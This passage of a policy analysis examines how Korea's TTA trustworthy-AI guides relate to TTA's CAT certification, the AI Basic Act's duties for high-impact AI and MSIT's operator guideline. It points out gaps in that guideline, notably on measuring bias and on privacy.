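The certificate also covers a model that companies can use for many purposes. A bank that built a loan-screening tool on Mi:dm would still have to check whether the tool rejected some groups unfairly, because that depends on the bank's instructions, data and cut-off scores as well as on the model.

TTA also certifies organisations under CAT. In May 2026 it certified the AI governance system of Gyeonggi Province, the first certificate in that category. DigitalToday reported that the reviewers applied ISO/IEC 38507, an international standard on how organisations adopt and use AI, and that the province's governor has final responsibility for the system.

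In August 2026, TTA launched a certificate for manufacturing AI that covers the work from collecting factory data to running the finished system. It grew out of a regional manufacturing data programme of the Ministry of SMEs and Startups. Hong lists international standards on data quality, AI testing and manufacturing systems as the certificate's basis, and doesn't mention the TTA guides. TTA has a separate certificate for usability. The Korea Times' *Hancom’s AI assistant earns TTA’s AX certification* reported that the software company Hancom obtained it for its office assistant. A buyer who sees only "TTA certified" therefore needs to ask which certificate a product has.

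It is unconfirmed how closely CAT follows the guides. The two probably overlap somewhat, because one TTA centre works on the guides and has a certification team. But the governance and manufacturing criteria in these reports come from international standards, and there is no sign that TTA certifies products against the healthcare, driving or other sector editions. The total number of CAT certificates is also unclear.

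### The AI Basic Act

The law overlaps most with the guides in its rules on high-impact AI. These cover systems that could seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights in listed areas, including healthcare, transport, hiring, loan screening, public services and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. Five sector editions (healthcare, autonomous driving, public services, hiring and policing) therefore deal with at least some high-impact AI. Generative AI is not a listed area, so the extra duties for high-impact AI apply to a generative AI service only if companies use it in one of those areas.

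Article 34 of the Act applies to operators, which are companies and public bodies that develop high-impact AI or offer products based on it. They must manage risks, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records. The Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026. According to Shin & Kim, MSIT then issued five guidelines, including one on operators' duties. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology released guidelines on obligations* (2026) dates that guideline to 22 January as well and describes it as interpreting existing duties without creating new ones.

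MSIT names the TTA guide, the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act as the main sources for its guideline, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*. It chose the TTA guide for its practical detail and its fit with Korean industry. A copy of the guideline on a third-party website describes Korea's AI Basic Act as not yet in force, so its wording may differ from the ministry's final text.

The table shows which TTA requirements MSIT matched to each duty. The numbers follow the 69-item list, which is in the same order as the hiring edition. The last column lists points in the ministry's rules and guidance that have no close equivalent among the 69 items.

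| Duty | Matching TTA requirements | What the ministry adds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 01 risk plan, 02 governance, 15-1 guidance on correct use | A judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Explanation | 05 details of data, 11 explanation of the model and results | A procedure for answering users who ask for an explanation |
| User protection | 03 test plan, 06-2 and 10 defences against attacks, 13 safe mode | A way to object to a decision, and a plan for compensation |
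| Human oversight | 13 safe mode and alerts | Training for the people who run or use the system |
| Records | 04 traceability | Evidence kept for five years |

The first addition fills the TTA list's gap on unacceptable risk, but the ministry's sample form handles the question less well. A company scores the severity and likelihood of a harm from one to five each and adds the scores, and a total of five or six counts as low risk. If a diagnostic tool could miss a fatal disease, the company might score that harm five for severity and one for likelihood, which would make a possible death low risk. Companies may set their own definitions and don't have to use the form, but small firms without risk specialists may well copy it unchanged.

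### The missing checks on bias

In an appendix, MSIT marks each of the 69 items as related or unrelated to operators' duties under the guideline. The next table groups the results by subject.

| Subject | Items | Related to the duties |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, governance and test plans (01–03) | 13 | 8 |
| Traceability and details of data (04, 05) | 14 | 9 |
| Abnormal data and attacks (06, 10) | 5 | 3 |
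| Bias in data, model and implementation (07, 09, 12) | 13 | 0 |
| Open-source libraries (08) | 3 | 0 |
| Explanation of the model and results (11) | 5 | 5 |
| Safe mode and alerts (13) | 6 | 6 |
| Users' understanding and scope of the service (14, 15) | 10 | 4 |
| **Total** | **69** | **35** |

The ministry marks all 13 items on removing bias as unrelated. It explains that the items it left out still matter for trustworthy AI but are too specific to be legal duties. This is reasonable for some of them, such as using several devices to collect data.

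The reason is weaker for item 09-1b, under which a developer chooses a numerical measure of bias and monitors it. The law could require operators to measure differences between groups and let them choose the method. The ministry currently links operators' duties to item 13-2a, a procedure for raising the alarm about discrimination, but not to the measurement in 09-1b, which a company could use to decide when to raise it.

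The guideline ends with a worked example for a fictional recruitment system called AI-Career. The example lists a register for fairness and bias among its documents, and defines a safety threshold as a value set in advance for detecting bias or poor quality. This suggests that a hiring company should track bias, but a company that relied only on the table of duties could leave it out.

The ministry's pairings also confirm that the TTA list offers little on privacy. The ministry asks whether an operator has informed people and obtained lawful consent before collecting their data, and it pairs this question with item 15-1a, which is about explaining the purpose of the service. It pairs the same item with a question about encryption and access rights, although a developer could fully explain a service's purpose without encrypting any data.

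The law sometimes covers the subject of an item marked "unrelated". For example, the ministry gives this mark to item 15-2a, on stating where users interact with AI, but article 31 requires operators to tell users in advance that a product uses high-impact or generative AI.

### Does following the guide count as compliance?

Following the TTA guide does not automatically count towards an operator's legal duties. Article 34(3) lets an operator count equivalent measures taken under another law, in the cases that the decree lists, but the TTA guide is not a law. MSIT also distinguishes the guide's voluntary items from its own questions about operators' duties, and those questions are themselves in a non-binding guideline.

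The guide can still save a company work. The ministry lets operators refer to existing documents instead of writing new ones for its sample form. A hiring company that has already recorded its risks, defences against attacks and data versions for the TTA checklist could use those records as evidence. It would still need to add the points in the last column of the first table. It would also have to publish the main parts of its plans (leaving out trade secrets) and the name and contact details of the person who supervises the system.

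A certificate might help in a similar way. In the guideline, the ministry wants larger operators to have either an independent internal team or an outside body assess their systems. CAT could serve as an outside assessment, but nothing in article 34 lets a certificate replace the duties. Article 30 of the Act separately covers support for testing and certification, according to the contents list (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026).

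Under the decree, if a developer has already taken the measures on risk, explanation and user protection, a company that offers the system to its own customers counts as having taken them too, unless it substantially changes the system. The company may also ask the developer for the information it needs, and the developer must try to cooperate. But a company that builds a high-impact system on a general-purpose model takes on the duties of a developer, and may depend on the model's supplier for answers about training data.

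When it published the draft decree, the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing administrative fines. If the period started when the Act took effect, it runs until at least January 2027.

The joint ministries' ethics principles of August 2026 are not binding either. The ministry relied on the TTA guide partly because it was based on the earlier ethics standards, so the new principles leave the operator guideline slightly out of date.

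### Evidence of use

The clearest evidence that the guides are used comes from the bodies that publish them. TTA based its standard on them, and MSIT used them for its operator guideline. There is much less evidence of use by companies. MSIT's guideline describes how Kakao, Naver, Microsoft, LinkedIn and others manage AI, but it does not present any of these cases as an application of the TTA guide. The KT and Gyeonggi certificates show that organisations use TTA's services, but not that they work through the 69 items.

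There appear to be no published figures on how many companies have completed the checklist, which items they skip or what they change as a result. No study appears to have measured whether the guides make AI systems safer or fairer.

### Objections to the voluntary approach

The main objection is that voluntary guidance helps the AI industry grow more than it prevents harm. Companies that already care about bias may welcome a list of checks, but others can ignore it. The Act only partly addresses this problem. Operators must carry out the duties in article 34, but the ministry can only recommend that they follow its detailed rules. Article 35, as quoted in MSIT's guideline on impact assessment, requires operators to make an effort to assess effects on basic rights before offering a high-impact product, so an operator that tries and gives up may have complied.

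Some in the industry think the Act already goes too far. BSA, a software industry association, urged the government to suspend articles 31 to 36, which include the duties on transparency, safety and high-impact AI. It also argued that the high-impact duties should apply to AI systems in specific uses rather than to the underlying models. BSA has a point, because a model's maker can't foresee every use. But companies that build on the model need information from its maker, and without a duty to provide it, they would have to rely on goodwill or a contract.

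Another objection concerns people who are affected by AI but don't use it. In the operator guideline, MSIT acknowledges that an accident at a nuclear plant would mostly harm the public, not the plant's AI users. It advises operators to consider such people when designing protections, but says this goes beyond the legal meaning of user protection. Pedestrians near a self-driving car could also be affected without counting as users. In the ministry's example of an AI video interview tool, however, job applicants count as users alongside the recruiters. TTA could help those who don't count as users with a small change to its guide, by adding affected people to the item on user characteristics.

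The best argument for keeping the technical checks voluntary is that MSIT and TTA can revise them quickly. They changed the list in both 2023 and 2024. Lawmakers would struggle to keep up, and a fixed legal list could require companies to run outdated tests. The argument is much weaker for basic results, such as measuring discrimination in hiring, than for methods.

The government could also encourage use of the guides without making them compulsory. Under article 35, public bodies that want to buy or use high-impact AI must give priority to products that have had an impact assessment. A similar preference for suppliers that publish their answers to the TTA checklist would give companies a commercial reason to complete it, and would let buyers see which items each supplier had skipped.
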